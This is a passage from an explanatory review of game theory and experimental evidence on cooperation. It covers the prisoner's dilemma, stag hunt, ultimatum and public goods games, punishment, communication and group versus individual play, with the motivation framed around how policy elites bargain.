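# How policy elites play strategic dilemmas: the experimental and behavioral evidence

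## What game theory predicts, and whom the experiments test

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists use it to model price wars and auctions, and political scientists apply it to arms races, crises and treaty talks. Much of this work concerns strategic dilemmas, situations in which each side's best choice depends on the other's and both can end up worse off if each pursues only its own interest. For each dilemma, the theory predicts an equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the others' choices. The standard version assumes that players care only about their own payoff.

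Experimenters have compared these predictions with real behavior since 1950, mostly by watching students play for small sums. Much later, researchers began to study whether policy elites behave like these students or like the players in the models. Policy elites are the people who make, negotiate or directly advise on public policy, such as legislators, diplomats, senior officials and military officers.

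### A single round of the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known strategic dilemma, came from the RAND Corporation, an American defense research institute, where the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, in which a prosecutor offers each one freedom for informing on the other, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In the game, two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, which means to gain at the other's expense. One common set of payoffs is shown below, with A's points first.

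| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A earns more by defecting either way, so defection "dominates" cooperation. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only equilibrium, because in any other outcome at least one player gains by switching.

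A needs to know only A's own payoffs to see that defecting is better whatever B does. Defecting is still better if A learns that B is honest and intends to cooperate. Taking turns does not help either. David Hume illustrated this in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer who gets help today has no selfish reason to return it tomorrow. His neighbor foresees this and doesn't help him, so both lose their harvests.

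Many observers expect agreements on advanced AI to fail in this way. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) describes the United States and China as caught in a prisoner's dilemma over military AI. The Dutch defense minister used the same phrase in February 2026 at a summit where only 35 of 85 countries signed a set of principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that Beijing would cheat, that verification is almost impossible, and that the chance of a treaty limiting cutting-edge work in autocracies is "essentially zero". How far the game supports these forecasts depends on whether decision makers behave like the players in the table and whether they meet only once.

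### Repetition, with and without a known end

Governments usually deal with each other many times. Repetition lets a player reward cooperation and punish defection, but in theory its effect depends heavily on how the game ends.

Suppose both players know that a game will last ten rounds. In round ten, they have no later rounds to consider, so both defect, as they would in a single-round game. Since nothing in round nine can change what happens in round ten, both defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Theorists call this backward induction, and it predicts that players who know which round is last will never cooperate.

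Each step is valid, but the assumptions are strong. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Each must also stay certain after watching the other cooperate for several rounds, which a rational player with these beliefs would not do. In 1982 the economist David Kreps and colleagues showed that two selfish, rational players can cooperate until close to the end if one thinks there is a small chance that the other is playing tit for tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other side's previous move. Real players also tend to cooperate for much of a long game of known length and defect in the last few rounds, so this pattern is weaker evidence against selfish rationality than it first appears.

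Now remove the known end. After every round the game continues with probability δ and otherwise stops. Let B follow a strategy of permanent retaliation: cooperate until A defects once, then defect for ever. If A always cooperates, A can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If A defects at once, A collects 5 now and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

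δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The top of the fraction is the one-time gain from cheating, and the bottom is the gap between exploiting a partner and living with mutual defection. B's threat is believable because once both sides are defecting forever, neither gains by stopping alone. At δ = 1/2 the game lasts only two rounds on average, so cooperation doesn't require a long game. Players do have to care about later payoffs, and impatience reduces the weight of those payoffs exactly as a lower chance of continuing would. The punishment must also be severe enough. If mutual defection paid 2 instead of 1, the required probability would rise to 2/3.

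Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, write the same condition as g/(1 + g). Here g is the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator, divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. With the payoffs above, g is 1, so the formula again gives 1/2.

Both cooperation and defection in a repeated game can therefore be consistent with the theory, even for players who care only about their own points. Two players who always defect are making best replies to each other at any value of δ, and when players are patient enough, a very large range of outcomes can be an equilibrium, a result known as the folk theorem. Anyone who argues from self-interest alone that a long-running agreement must collapse, or that it will last, has to explain why the players would settle on that equilibrium. Showing that cooperation is an equilibrium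 is not enough to predict it, because Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled choices from 15 experimental papers and found that many subjects defect even where it is one.

### The stag hunt

Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In a typical version, each earns 4 from a shared stag, a hunter who waits for the stag alone earns 0, and a hare is worth 3 whatever the other person does. Each hunter does best by matching the other's choice, so hunting stag together and each hunting hare are both equilibria. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium.

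Doubt about the other hunter can prevent cooperation. Hunting stag is the better choice only for someone who puts the chance of the other's cooperation above 3/4, since 4 × 3/4 equals the certain 3 from a hare. Information about the other side, which is useless in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, can therefore determine the best choice. If one hunter visibly sets off after the stag first, the other does best to follow. A government that believes it is in a stag hunt with a rival therefore has good reason to reassure that rival, while one that sees a prisoner's dilemma will look to inspections, penalties and the length of the relationship.

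Repetition makes the two games more alike. Once the continuation probability δ is high enough, the repeated prisoner's dilemma also has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and a cautious player worries about cooperating alone. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation is worthwhile for A at a δ of 0.5 if A is sure that B will cooperate until A defects and then defect forever. If A thinks B is equally likely to defect from the start, the required δ rises to 0.6. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation becomes common only where it remains clearly worthwhile despite this sort of doubt.

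### The ultimatum game

Bargaining raises a different problem: how to divide a gain that both sides want. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, proposes how to divide a fixed sum, say $100. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing.

A selfish responder should accept any positive amount, because refusing leaves them with nothing. A selfish proposer who knows this offers almost nothing. There are other equilibria. For example, a responder who would refuse anything under $40 and a proposer who offers exactly $40 are also making best replies to each other. Theorists usually discard these equilibria because the threat to refuse isn't credible, since a selfish responder who was actually offered $10 would take it.

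LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues write in *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* that formal models of international bargaining widely assume players are rational and selfish in this way. But people in many societies often propose even splits and usually reject offers below about a quarter of the sum. A rejection is a form of costly punishment, in which a player gives up some of their own payoff to reduce someone else's. It can protect a weaker party from an insultingly low offer, but it can also destroy a deal that would have left both sides better off.

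### Unselfish choices and irrational ones

A responder who turns down $10 can be rational, depending on what the responder wants. In economics, rationality requires consistent preferences, but those preferences can be for anything.

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested whether people can choose consistently without being selfish. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner, and varied what the tokens were worth. In one decision a token was worth 3 points to the student who kept it and 1 to the partner; in another the values were reversed. A student who picked one division of points when a second was available should not later pick the second when the first would have taken fewer tokens. Apart from trivial slips, more than 98% of the students made choices that fit a stable set of preferences, although a student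 choosing at random would have had about a four-in-five chance of breaking this rule. Yet fewer than a quarter were perfectly selfish. Others consistently equalized payoffs, or gave each token to whoever would gain more from it.

Some of the unselfish preferences were unkind. In one session, Andreoni and Miller let students shrink both players' payoffs together, and 23% were willing to lose money to make their partner lose money too.

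Preferences like these change which game people are playing. An experimenter can set the money payoffs at 5, 3, 1 and 0, but a player whose guilt about cheating a cooperative partner would outweigh two points values the 5 at less than 3. For that player, the game is a stag hunt. Such a player is a conditional cooperator, someone who cooperates as long as others do, and can be rational without acting as game theory predicts a selfish player would.

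Overconfidence is an error of judgment. It means being more certain of one's judgments than their accuracy warrants, which is a fault whatever the person's goals. It is harder for diplomats to plan for a counterpart who is quite sure of something false than for one who is known to prefer equal shares, because they can write equal shares into a treaty.

### Who takes part

*How to make elite experiments work in International Relations* (Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund, 2021) includes legislators, senior judges, ambassadors, military representatives, presidents and prime ministers among elites. Researchers can seldom recruit top leaders, so they often study advisers, diplomats and former officeholders instead. Studies also define elites differently. LeVeck and colleagues recruited 102 "policy and business elites", of whom 67 had held high-level government posts, 27 were corporate strategists,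 and eight came from think tanks and other nongovernmental organizations. Some of them are not policy elites as defined here.

Recruiting even a hundred such people is slow. They are busy, wary of researchers who probe them, and reluctant to reveal how they reach decisions. They also have reputations and careers to protect. Duck of Minerva's *Elite Experiments* (2021) recounts that elites took part more readily when they were assured of anonymity and ethical approval and understood what they would gain.

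In *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making*, Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor (2013) pointed out that nearly all the experimental work political scientists drew on used students, although elites make most of the pivotal decisions. Students are easier to recruit because they are already on campus, and thousands of people do small paid tasks on Amazon's online marketplace Mechanical Turk. LeVeck and colleagues compared 102 elites with 132 students and 1,007 of these online workers, which gives some idea of how much harder elites are to recruit.

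Using students in place of elites could mislead in either direction. Hafner-Burton and colleagues argued that experience makes elites more skilled at strategic bargaining but also more prone to overconfidence. Telling students to imagine themselves in office does not solve the problem. Dietrich and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Jonathan Renshon and Joshua Kertzer in which asking participants to think like leaders made hawks more hawkish and doves more dovish. The most useful studies give elites and ordinary people the same task and compare their answers.

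### What the participants do

In some studies, participants play a game for money. LeVeck and colleagues had elites bargain with elites, and students with students, over a $100 lottery prize. A responder who demanded too much could lose a share of the prize. But the stake was small for a former member of Congress, and no voters or allies were watching.

In a survey experiment, researchers describe a hypothetical crisis or proposed treaty, randomly assign respondents to read different versions, and compare their answers. Because assignment is random, a difference in average answers beyond sampling noise reflects the change in the scenario. Researchers can use this method to study decisions about war and treaties that no laboratory could stage for real. Michael Tomz and colleagues used it with Israeli parliamentarians to study how public opinion affects foreign policy choices. But respondents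 bear no consequences for their answers, so officials may endorse actions in a questionnaire that they would never risk in office.

Judgment tasks involve no opponent. For example, participants might estimate the probability that a statement is true, and researchers then compare these estimates with the facts. The results can reveal overconfidence, which can make a negotiation fail even when both sides want a deal, but they do not measure willingness to cooperate.

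Each design therefore has its own problem of external validity, the extent to which a result holds for people, stakes and settings other than those studied. Participants in money games make real choices but over trivial sums, while respondents in survey experiments answer questions about grave matters without facing any consequences. When both designs produce similar findings about how elites behave, the evidence is much stronger than either provides alone.

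## Cooperation, punishment and late defection among ordinary players

We need to know how other people play before we can judge whether legislators or officers play unusually. Most of the evidence comes from university students. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and cooperation*, pooled 2,340 cooperation rates from experiments with 229,528 participants. The *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* reports that students and non-students cooperated about equally after adjustment for differences between the games. However, "non-student" is a broad category, and the comparison can't show how officials would play.

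### Strangers who meet once

In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, some people cooperate even though defecting always pays more. How many do so depends on the payoffs and on practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed six versions in which players changed partners after every round. By the seventh game, between 5% and 42% of players cooperated, depending on the version. Cooperation fell with practice, from 34% in the first game to 14% in the seventh, across all the versions where selfish players could not sustain cooperation in equilibrium, including a few that lasted two rounds on average.

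Researchers disagree about which payoffs most affect cooperation. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, compared 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. In one-shot games, risk (the danger of cooperating alone) best explained the differences between studies. In games with a known number of rounds, temptation (the gain from exploiting a cooperator) explained them better. But *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020) reports an experiment on one-shot games in which temptation had the largest effect and risk had no significant effect. This experiment is better evidence about causes because it varied risk and temptation separately, whereas Mengel compared studies that differed in many other ways. If its result is right, reducing the gain from exploiting a cooperator increases cooperation more than reducing the cooperator's loss.

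### Games with no known end

In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method that experimenters still use for open-ended games, in which a random draw with known odds decides after each round whether the game continues. In their experiment, raising the chance of another round from 10.5% to 89.5% increased first-round cooperation only from 19% to 36%. However, each person played just one game at each setting, against a programmed opponent. In later experiments people played many games against each other. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 of these players and estimated how they would have behaved with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs. The table gives the estimated share who cooperate in the first round.

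| Chance of another round | 10.5% | 50% | 89.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners barely respond to the odds that a game will continue, much as in 1978, while experienced players respond strongly. Beginners do seem to understand the odds from the start. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), players guessed 1.96 rounds for games that lasted two on average, and 3.81 for games that lasted four. They had to learn how other people play. A player whose last partner opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next game, usually with a different partner.

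Players' expectations about their partners matter because cooperating alone earns the lowest payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is worthwhile only if a player is at least 50% confident that the partner will cooperate too when the probability of another round is 0.6. The required confidence falls to 20% at a probability of 0.75 and 6% at 0.9. In the pooled experiments where 50% confidence was enough, 54% of players cooperated in the first game and 63% in the fifteenth. In the other experiments, cooperation fell from 36% to 20%.

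Very few people cooperate regardless of what their partner does. In 15 of the 17 versions of the game that Dal Bó and Fréchette examined, most players used one of three strategies: always defecting, tit for tat, or permanent retaliation after a first defection. The mix depends heavily on payoffs. In one experiment with a three-in-four chance of another round, an estimated 66% of players always defected when cheating paid well. When it paid little, an estimated 0% always defected and 55% played tit for tat.

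### Games with a known end

Backward induction predicts that no one will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed five earlier experiments with 340 players and then ran their own with undergraduates at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly drawn partner and a known length of four or eight rounds. Partners earned 51 points each when both cooperated and 39 each when both defected. When only one defected, the defector earned 87 and the cooperator 5 under the harsh payoffs, or 63 and 22 under the mild ones.

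A simple calculation shows how attractive cooperation is in each version. Suppose the partner either cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good, with probability p, or defects throughout. Rescale the points so that a round of mutual defection is worth 0 and a round of mutual cooperation is worth 1. Let g be the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator and ℓ the loss from cooperating alone. Over H rounds, a player who cooperates conditionally earns H with the first kind of partner and loses ℓ with the second. A player who always defects earns 1 + g with the first and nothing with the second. The two plans are equally good when

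pH − (1 − p)ℓ = p(1 + g), or p = ℓ/(H − 1 + ℓ − g).

Any player more confident than this does better by cooperating than by defecting throughout. The next table shows that level of confidence alongside what the students did from their sixteenth game on.

| Version | Confidence needed | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh payoffs, 4 rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% |
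| Harsh payoffs, 8 rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Mild payoffs, 4 rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Mild payoffs, 8 rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% |

The two middle rows compare an eight-round game with a four-round game that required the same confidence. The difference in cooperation, 57% versus 45%, was not statistically significant. Many researchers had assumed that people cooperate in long games because they can't reason backward through so many rounds, which would predict clearly more cooperation in the eight-round game. Longer games seem to attract cooperation mainly because there is more to gain, while a conditional cooperator still risks only one bad round.

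Hardly anyone cooperated in the last round. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether experience makes defection start earlier. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found in 1986 that it did, while Andreoni and Miller found in a 1993 experiment that defection started later. Embrey and colleagues found two kinds of learning with opposite effects. Beginners switch erratically between defecting and cooperating. With practice, most settle on a threshold rule, cooperating as long as the partner does and then defecting from some chosen round onward. In the mild eight-round games, the share of play that fit such a rule rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. As the stray early defections disappear, cooperation seems to be growing.

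Meanwhile, the thresholds move earlier, because the best reply to any threshold is to defect one round sooner. Students learned this slowly, over many games, by having partners defect before they did. Among pairs that got past the first round of a mild eight-round game, the most common point of breakdown came about one round earlier for every ten games played.

Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated a thousand games. In the mild eight-round version, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% long after the point where the real sessions stopped, although it was still falling. In the other three versions it soon dropped below 10%. When the researchers gave the harsh payoffs to simulated students from the mild eight-round version, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. The speed of unraveling therefore depended mostly on the payoffs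 rather than the players. It also depended on repeated practice, and few governments go through the same ending thirty times.

An uncertain ending does not always increase cooperation at the start of a game. Dal Bó found more cooperation with random endings than with fixed endings of the same expected length, but his fixed games lasted at most four rounds. In *Infinitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, Cooper and Kagel (2019) compared games of exactly ten rounds with games that ended randomly after an average of ten. Among people playing as individuals, both partners cooperated in the opening round of the first game 46% of the time with a fixed ending and 19% with a random one. In later games the rates were 39% and 37%. The confidence formula fits this result, because it gives the same value for fixed and random endings when the expected length is the same. Later in each game, however,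 cooperation held steady under random endings and fell steeply under fixed ones. Players anticipate this. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players to predict their partners' moves and found that the predictions were generally accurate and differed between the two kinds of game.

### The reputation model

Early cooperation and late defection can also come from selfish players who suspect that a partner might play tit for tat. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps and colleagues, 1982) models this behavior, and a rough calculation with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 illustrates the idea.

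Suppose A is selfish, the game has n rounds, and A sees a 5% chance that B plays tit for tat. Make the worst assumption about the other 95%, that B defects from the start. A can defect throughout. Or A can open with cooperation, continue as long as B does, and defect only in the last round. Against tit for tat, the second plan earns 2(n − 1) points more than the first. Against a constant defector it costs 1 point, in the opening round. Cooperating first is better when

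0.05 × 2(n − 1) > 0.95,

which holds for any game of eleven rounds or more. A should therefore open with cooperation although B will very probably defect.

B is in fact selfish but knows how A is thinking. If B defects early, B earns 5 once, reveals that it is selfish, and gets 1 in most rounds after that. B does better by imitating a tit-for-tat player. As the end approaches, there is less future cooperation to protect, and eventually one of them defects. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds lost to defection has an upper limit that does not rise with the length of the game. The kind of doubt matters, because a suspicion that the other side might defect no matter what does not support cooperation.

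Some evidence favors this account. Embrey and colleagues cite experiments by two other teams that separated strategic motives from kindness and found that cooperation was mainly strategic. But committed cooperators played only a modest role in Embrey and colleagues' own simulations, where cooperation unraveled only slightly faster without the most cooperative students. The students also revised their expectations from one game to the next, which the 1982 model leaves out.

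### Public goods and the decline in contributions

Many agreements have more than two parties, and experimenters study these with the public goods game. In a typical version, each of four players receives 20 tokens and privately decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 to every player, including the one who gave it. The players then see what the others gave, and a new round begins. If all four give everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing, in a single round or in any round of a game with a known end.

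Contributions usually start well above zero, often at around half of the tokens, and then decline. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) describe this pattern as the usual result in repeated games without special rules. Conditional cooperation helps explain the decline. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 students how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and about 30% gave nothing in every case. Most of the conditional cooperators also offered slightly less than the others' average. Contributions in a group like this fall over time because many members give slightly less than the previous round's average.

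Some early generosity may be error. Embrey and colleagues mention a 2016 study by Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West, who had people play public goods games with computers as well as with other people. They concluded that much behavior that looks like concern for others comes from misunderstanding how to earn the most. To the extent that they are right, part of the decline in contributions is people learning the rules, and one would expect experienced negotiators to contribute less from the start.

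### Paying to punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to each round, in which players saw one another's contributions and could spend their own money to reduce another player's earnings. Contributions rose as soon as punishment became available, climbed close to the maximum in groups that stayed together, and fell again when the experimenters removed the option. The option should have had no effect on selfish players, who would never pay to punish in the last round and, by backward induction, would not do so earlier either.

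Players who stay in the same group might punish free riders to raise their own later earnings, since a free rider who reforms will contribute more. Fehr and Gächter tested this in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002) by regrouping 240 students so that no two met more than once. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. Punishers could not benefit if their targets reformed, yet 84% of the students punished at least once. In most cases, someone who contributed more than average punished someone who contributed less. Contributions rose in this experiment too.

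*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 estimates from 76 papers on several kinds of social dilemma. Punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and reward by 0.51, but the difference was not statistically significant. An effect of 0.70 means that the average person in a game with punishment cooperates more than about three-quarters of people do in games without it.

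Incentives worked better when the person using them had to pay to do so. Balliet and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that someone who pays to punish seems to care about the group. Punishment was also more effective in groups that stayed together. Incentives from the players and from a central authority did not clearly differ in effectiveness, which is mildly encouraging for agreements with no authority above the parties.

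More cooperation does not always leave a group richer. In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, each token spent on punishment took four tokens from the group's total earnings, and Balliet and colleagues warn that incentives can be an effective but very inefficient remedy. The effect of punishment on cooperation also varies widely between studies. Jin and colleagues report a similar mean effect in their supplement, 0.60, from 214 estimates in 91 studies, but they would expect a new study's effect to fall anywhere between −0.64 and 1.84. Punishment therefore probably reduces cooperation in some settings.

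For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the same public goods game with students in 16 cities. Nearly everywhere, players punished free riders. In some cities they also punished people who had given at least as much as the punisher, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne and common in Athens and Muscat. It was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weaker. When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. Governments that penalize each other have no shared court to rule on who cheated first, so the Boston result may not predict what they would do.

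### Talking before playing

Letting players talk raises cooperation more, on average, than letting them punish. In theory, talking should have no effect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because a selfish player can promise to cooperate and then defect. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. Face-to-face discussion raised it by 1.21 and written messages by 0.46. The effect was stronger in larger groups, and it made no significant difference whether people talked before or during the game.

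Jin and colleagues also found, in a larger collection of studies, that communication was associated with more cooperation. In their main analysis, communication helped most in games where the payoffs put players in the sharpest conflict, but this pattern was no longer statistically clear when they counted only games between real participants.

Promises explain only a minor part of why conversation increases cooperation. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, separated three ways conversation could help: people may feel closer to each other, they may commit themselves by promising, or they may learn whether the other person is the cooperative type. Communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and roughly 74% of the increase came from recognizing the other's type. This fits the evidence on conditional cooperators, who need reason to believe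 they won't be cooperating alone. It may also help explain why written messages raise cooperation less, since they give a reader less to judge the writer by. *The Effect of Virtual Communication Channels on Human Behavior* (Walther, 2025), a review of 21 studies, also starts from the premise that video calls and text chats differ in how much information they convey.

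## Groups compared with individuals

Most people in the experiments above played alone, but groups make most foreign policy decisions, as *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) points out. A cabinet or a negotiating team might think more carefully than any one of its members. It might also be more suspicious of a rival, or more willing to exploit one to benefit its own people. Psychologists who compare groups with individuals in the prisoner's dilemma generally find that groups defect more. Economists have found that teams defect more at first but can end up cooperating more than individuals.

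### The discontinuity effect

In the psychologists' standard experiment, some participants play a prisoner's dilemma one against one, and others play in small groups, often of three. Group members discuss the game, agree on a choice and share what they earn. Groups tend to compete more against other groups than individuals do against other individuals, a difference psychologists call the discontinuity effect. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) reviewed 130 comparisons and found that the effect was general but varied with the experiment's design.

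The gap between groups and individuals was wider when a group had to make one joint decision than when each member chose separately. It was also wider when the payoffs put the two sides in severe rather than mild conflict, and when participants could talk freely. It was narrower when the experimenter made opponents reciprocate than when the experimenter made them cooperate or let them choose for themselves.

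Wildschut and colleagues trace the effect to greater fear and greed between groups. *Coping with noise in social dilemmas* (Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues, 2017) explains where each comes from. Fear is greater because people learn to think of groups as more aggressive and deceitful than individuals, so defecting against a group feels like self-defense. Greed is greater because members feel obliged to benefit their own group and back one another's competitive proposals, support that someone deciding alone lacks. Members are also anonymous within the group, so no one person has to answer for a selfish choice.

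Fear and greed help explain why the opponent's behavior matters. A group has nothing to fear from an opponent who always cooperates, so if it defects, it does so out of greed. If the opponent reciprocates, greed soon leaves the group worse off, because the opponent answers each defection with another.

The result about talking is more surprising, since conversation raises cooperation on average. Talking could still widen the gap if it helps two individuals cooperate more than it helps two groups.

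Facing a group can also make individuals more competitive. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* (2007) had three people play against what they believed were three others, and varied whether each side had to follow a majority vote. Participants competed least when neither side voted and most when both did. When only one side voted, it made no significant difference which side it was. A leader who decides alone may therefore be more competitive toward a rival committee than toward a rival leader.

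### Payoffs that shrink or reverse the effect

Rivals might be playing a game other than the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, each side does best by competing while the other gives way, but if both compete, both get their worst result. Wolf, Insko and colleagues (2008), in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes*, found that groups competed more than individuals in both Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. They found no significant difference in Leader and Battle of the Sexes, two games where both sides gain if they coordinate but one gains more than the other. In those games, both individuals and groups took turns getting the larger prize. The players still saw themselves as two groups, so a sense of "us and them" does not by itself make groups more competitive than individuals.

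Wolf and colleagues then ran Chicken with two sets of payoffs. When the payoffs for mutual competition were very low, the gap between groups and individuals disappeared. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers will not attack each other because neither would survive.

Some made-up payoffs illustrate the logic. Suppose each side earns 3 if both give way and 0 if both compete. If only one competes, it earns 5 and the other earns 1. Let p be the chance that the other side gives way. Competing pays better when

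5p > 3p + (1 − p), or p > 1/3.

If each side instead loses 20 points when both compete, competing has the higher expected score only when p is above 21/23, or about 91%. With a threshold that high, even a greedy group has good reason to hold back. Similarly, a prisoner's dilemma becomes Chicken if mutual defection is made worse than being exploited. Defecting is then the best choice only if the other side cooperates.

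Uncertainty about outcomes can reverse the discontinuity effect. In *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther reproduced the usual effect in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but groups cooperated more than individuals when chance also affected the outcomes. Gong and colleagues concluded that three of the main causes of the effect were weaker in this version. Since governments rarely know exactly what an agreement will bring them, the ordinary game may exaggerate how much less groups cooperate than individuals.

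### Answering to one's own side

A negotiator who meets a rival alone may still have to justify the result at home. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (2015) tests how much this accountability matters. At the University of Southampton, 236 female undergraduates sat in separate cubicles, and each played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the person in the cubicle opposite. Some played for themselves. Others belonged to groups of three that expected to share their earnings, although each member made her own choice. Each pair talked by video for a minute before deciding.

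The researchers told some of the women that they would meet the two others on their side of the room afterward to discuss their decisions, and told the rest that their choices would stay anonymous. The table shows how many competed.

| | Playing for herself | Playing for a group |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected to discuss her choice** | 14% | 50% |
| **Choice stayed private** | 17% | 26% |

Accountability nearly doubled competition among group members but had no significant effect on competition among women playing for themselves. When choices stayed private, the difference in competition between groups and individuals was not statistically significant.

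Group members who expected to meet their teammates were about as likely as those who didn't to think their teammates wanted them to compete. Accountability therefore seems to have made them act on a belief they already held. They also overestimated how competitive their own side was. When choices were private, group members guessed on average that 57% of their teammates had competed (1.14 of the two), when the actual rate was 26%. Women playing for themselves similarly guessed that 38% of the others on their side of the room had competed, when the rate was 17%. A delegate who overestimates how competitive colleagues are may bargain harder than those colleagues would want.

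This was a single round among young women, and an earlier experiment had found women's groups more competitive than men's when the conflict of interest was severe. But the result agrees with other work. Brad Pinter and colleagues found in 2007 that group leaders who had to answer to their members competed more than leaders who did not. In bargaining experiments, accountable representatives concede less, use more contentious tactics and reach fewer agreements. Researchers have also found the basic discontinuity effect among Japanese participants and in a negotiation over several issues.

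### Teams that play many games

Economists have had both teams and individuals play the two kinds of repeated game compared earlier, which shows how groups play once they have had practice. In an experiment published in 2016, John Kagel and Peter McGee used games of exactly ten rounds. Cooper and Kagel (2023), in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, used the same payoffs with students from the same university, but gave each game a 90% chance of continuing after every round, so that games lasted ten rounds on average.

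In both experiments, each team had two members, who chatted by computer and had to agree on a move. Cooper and Kagel paid each teammate the team's full earnings, so being in a team didn't reduce anyone's stake. Each side earned 105 points per round when both cooperated and 75 when both defected. When only one defected, it earned 175 and the other earned 5. A side does better to open with cooperation if it believes there is more than a 26% chance that the other is a conditional cooperator, according to the confidence formula from the previous section.

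The next table compares the teams' rates of mutual cooperation in the first round with the individuals' rates given earlier. The final column covers the last game that both teams and individuals had time to play.

| | First game | Last shared game |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, exactly ten rounds | 46% | 39% |
| Teams, exactly ten rounds | 12% | 52% |
| Individuals, random ending | 19% | 37% |
| Teams, random ending | 10% | 55% |

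Teams began less cooperative than individuals, as the psychologists would expect, but became more cooperative within a few games. In the first three ten-round games, both sides cooperated in the opening round 27% of the time when teams played each other and 41% of the time when individuals did. In later games the rates were 51% and 32%. Teams learned to cooperate even though they had less reason to at first. In the early ten-round games, opening with cooperation raised a team's expected earnings by only 22 points per game, compared with 92 for an individual.

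Cooper and Kagel ran only six sessions of each kind. In a simple comparison of sessions, the faster rise among teams in games with random endings is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.075). It is significant in regressions that account for players' experience and the length of the games.

Teams were also steadier than individuals, both in cooperating and in defecting. When both sides cooperated in the opening round, 16% of pairs of individuals were no longer both cooperating by the third round, compared with 1.4% of pairs of teams. After a round of mutual defection, the chance that either side would change its move in the next round was 5.0% for individuals and 1.7% for teams.

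### What teammates discussed

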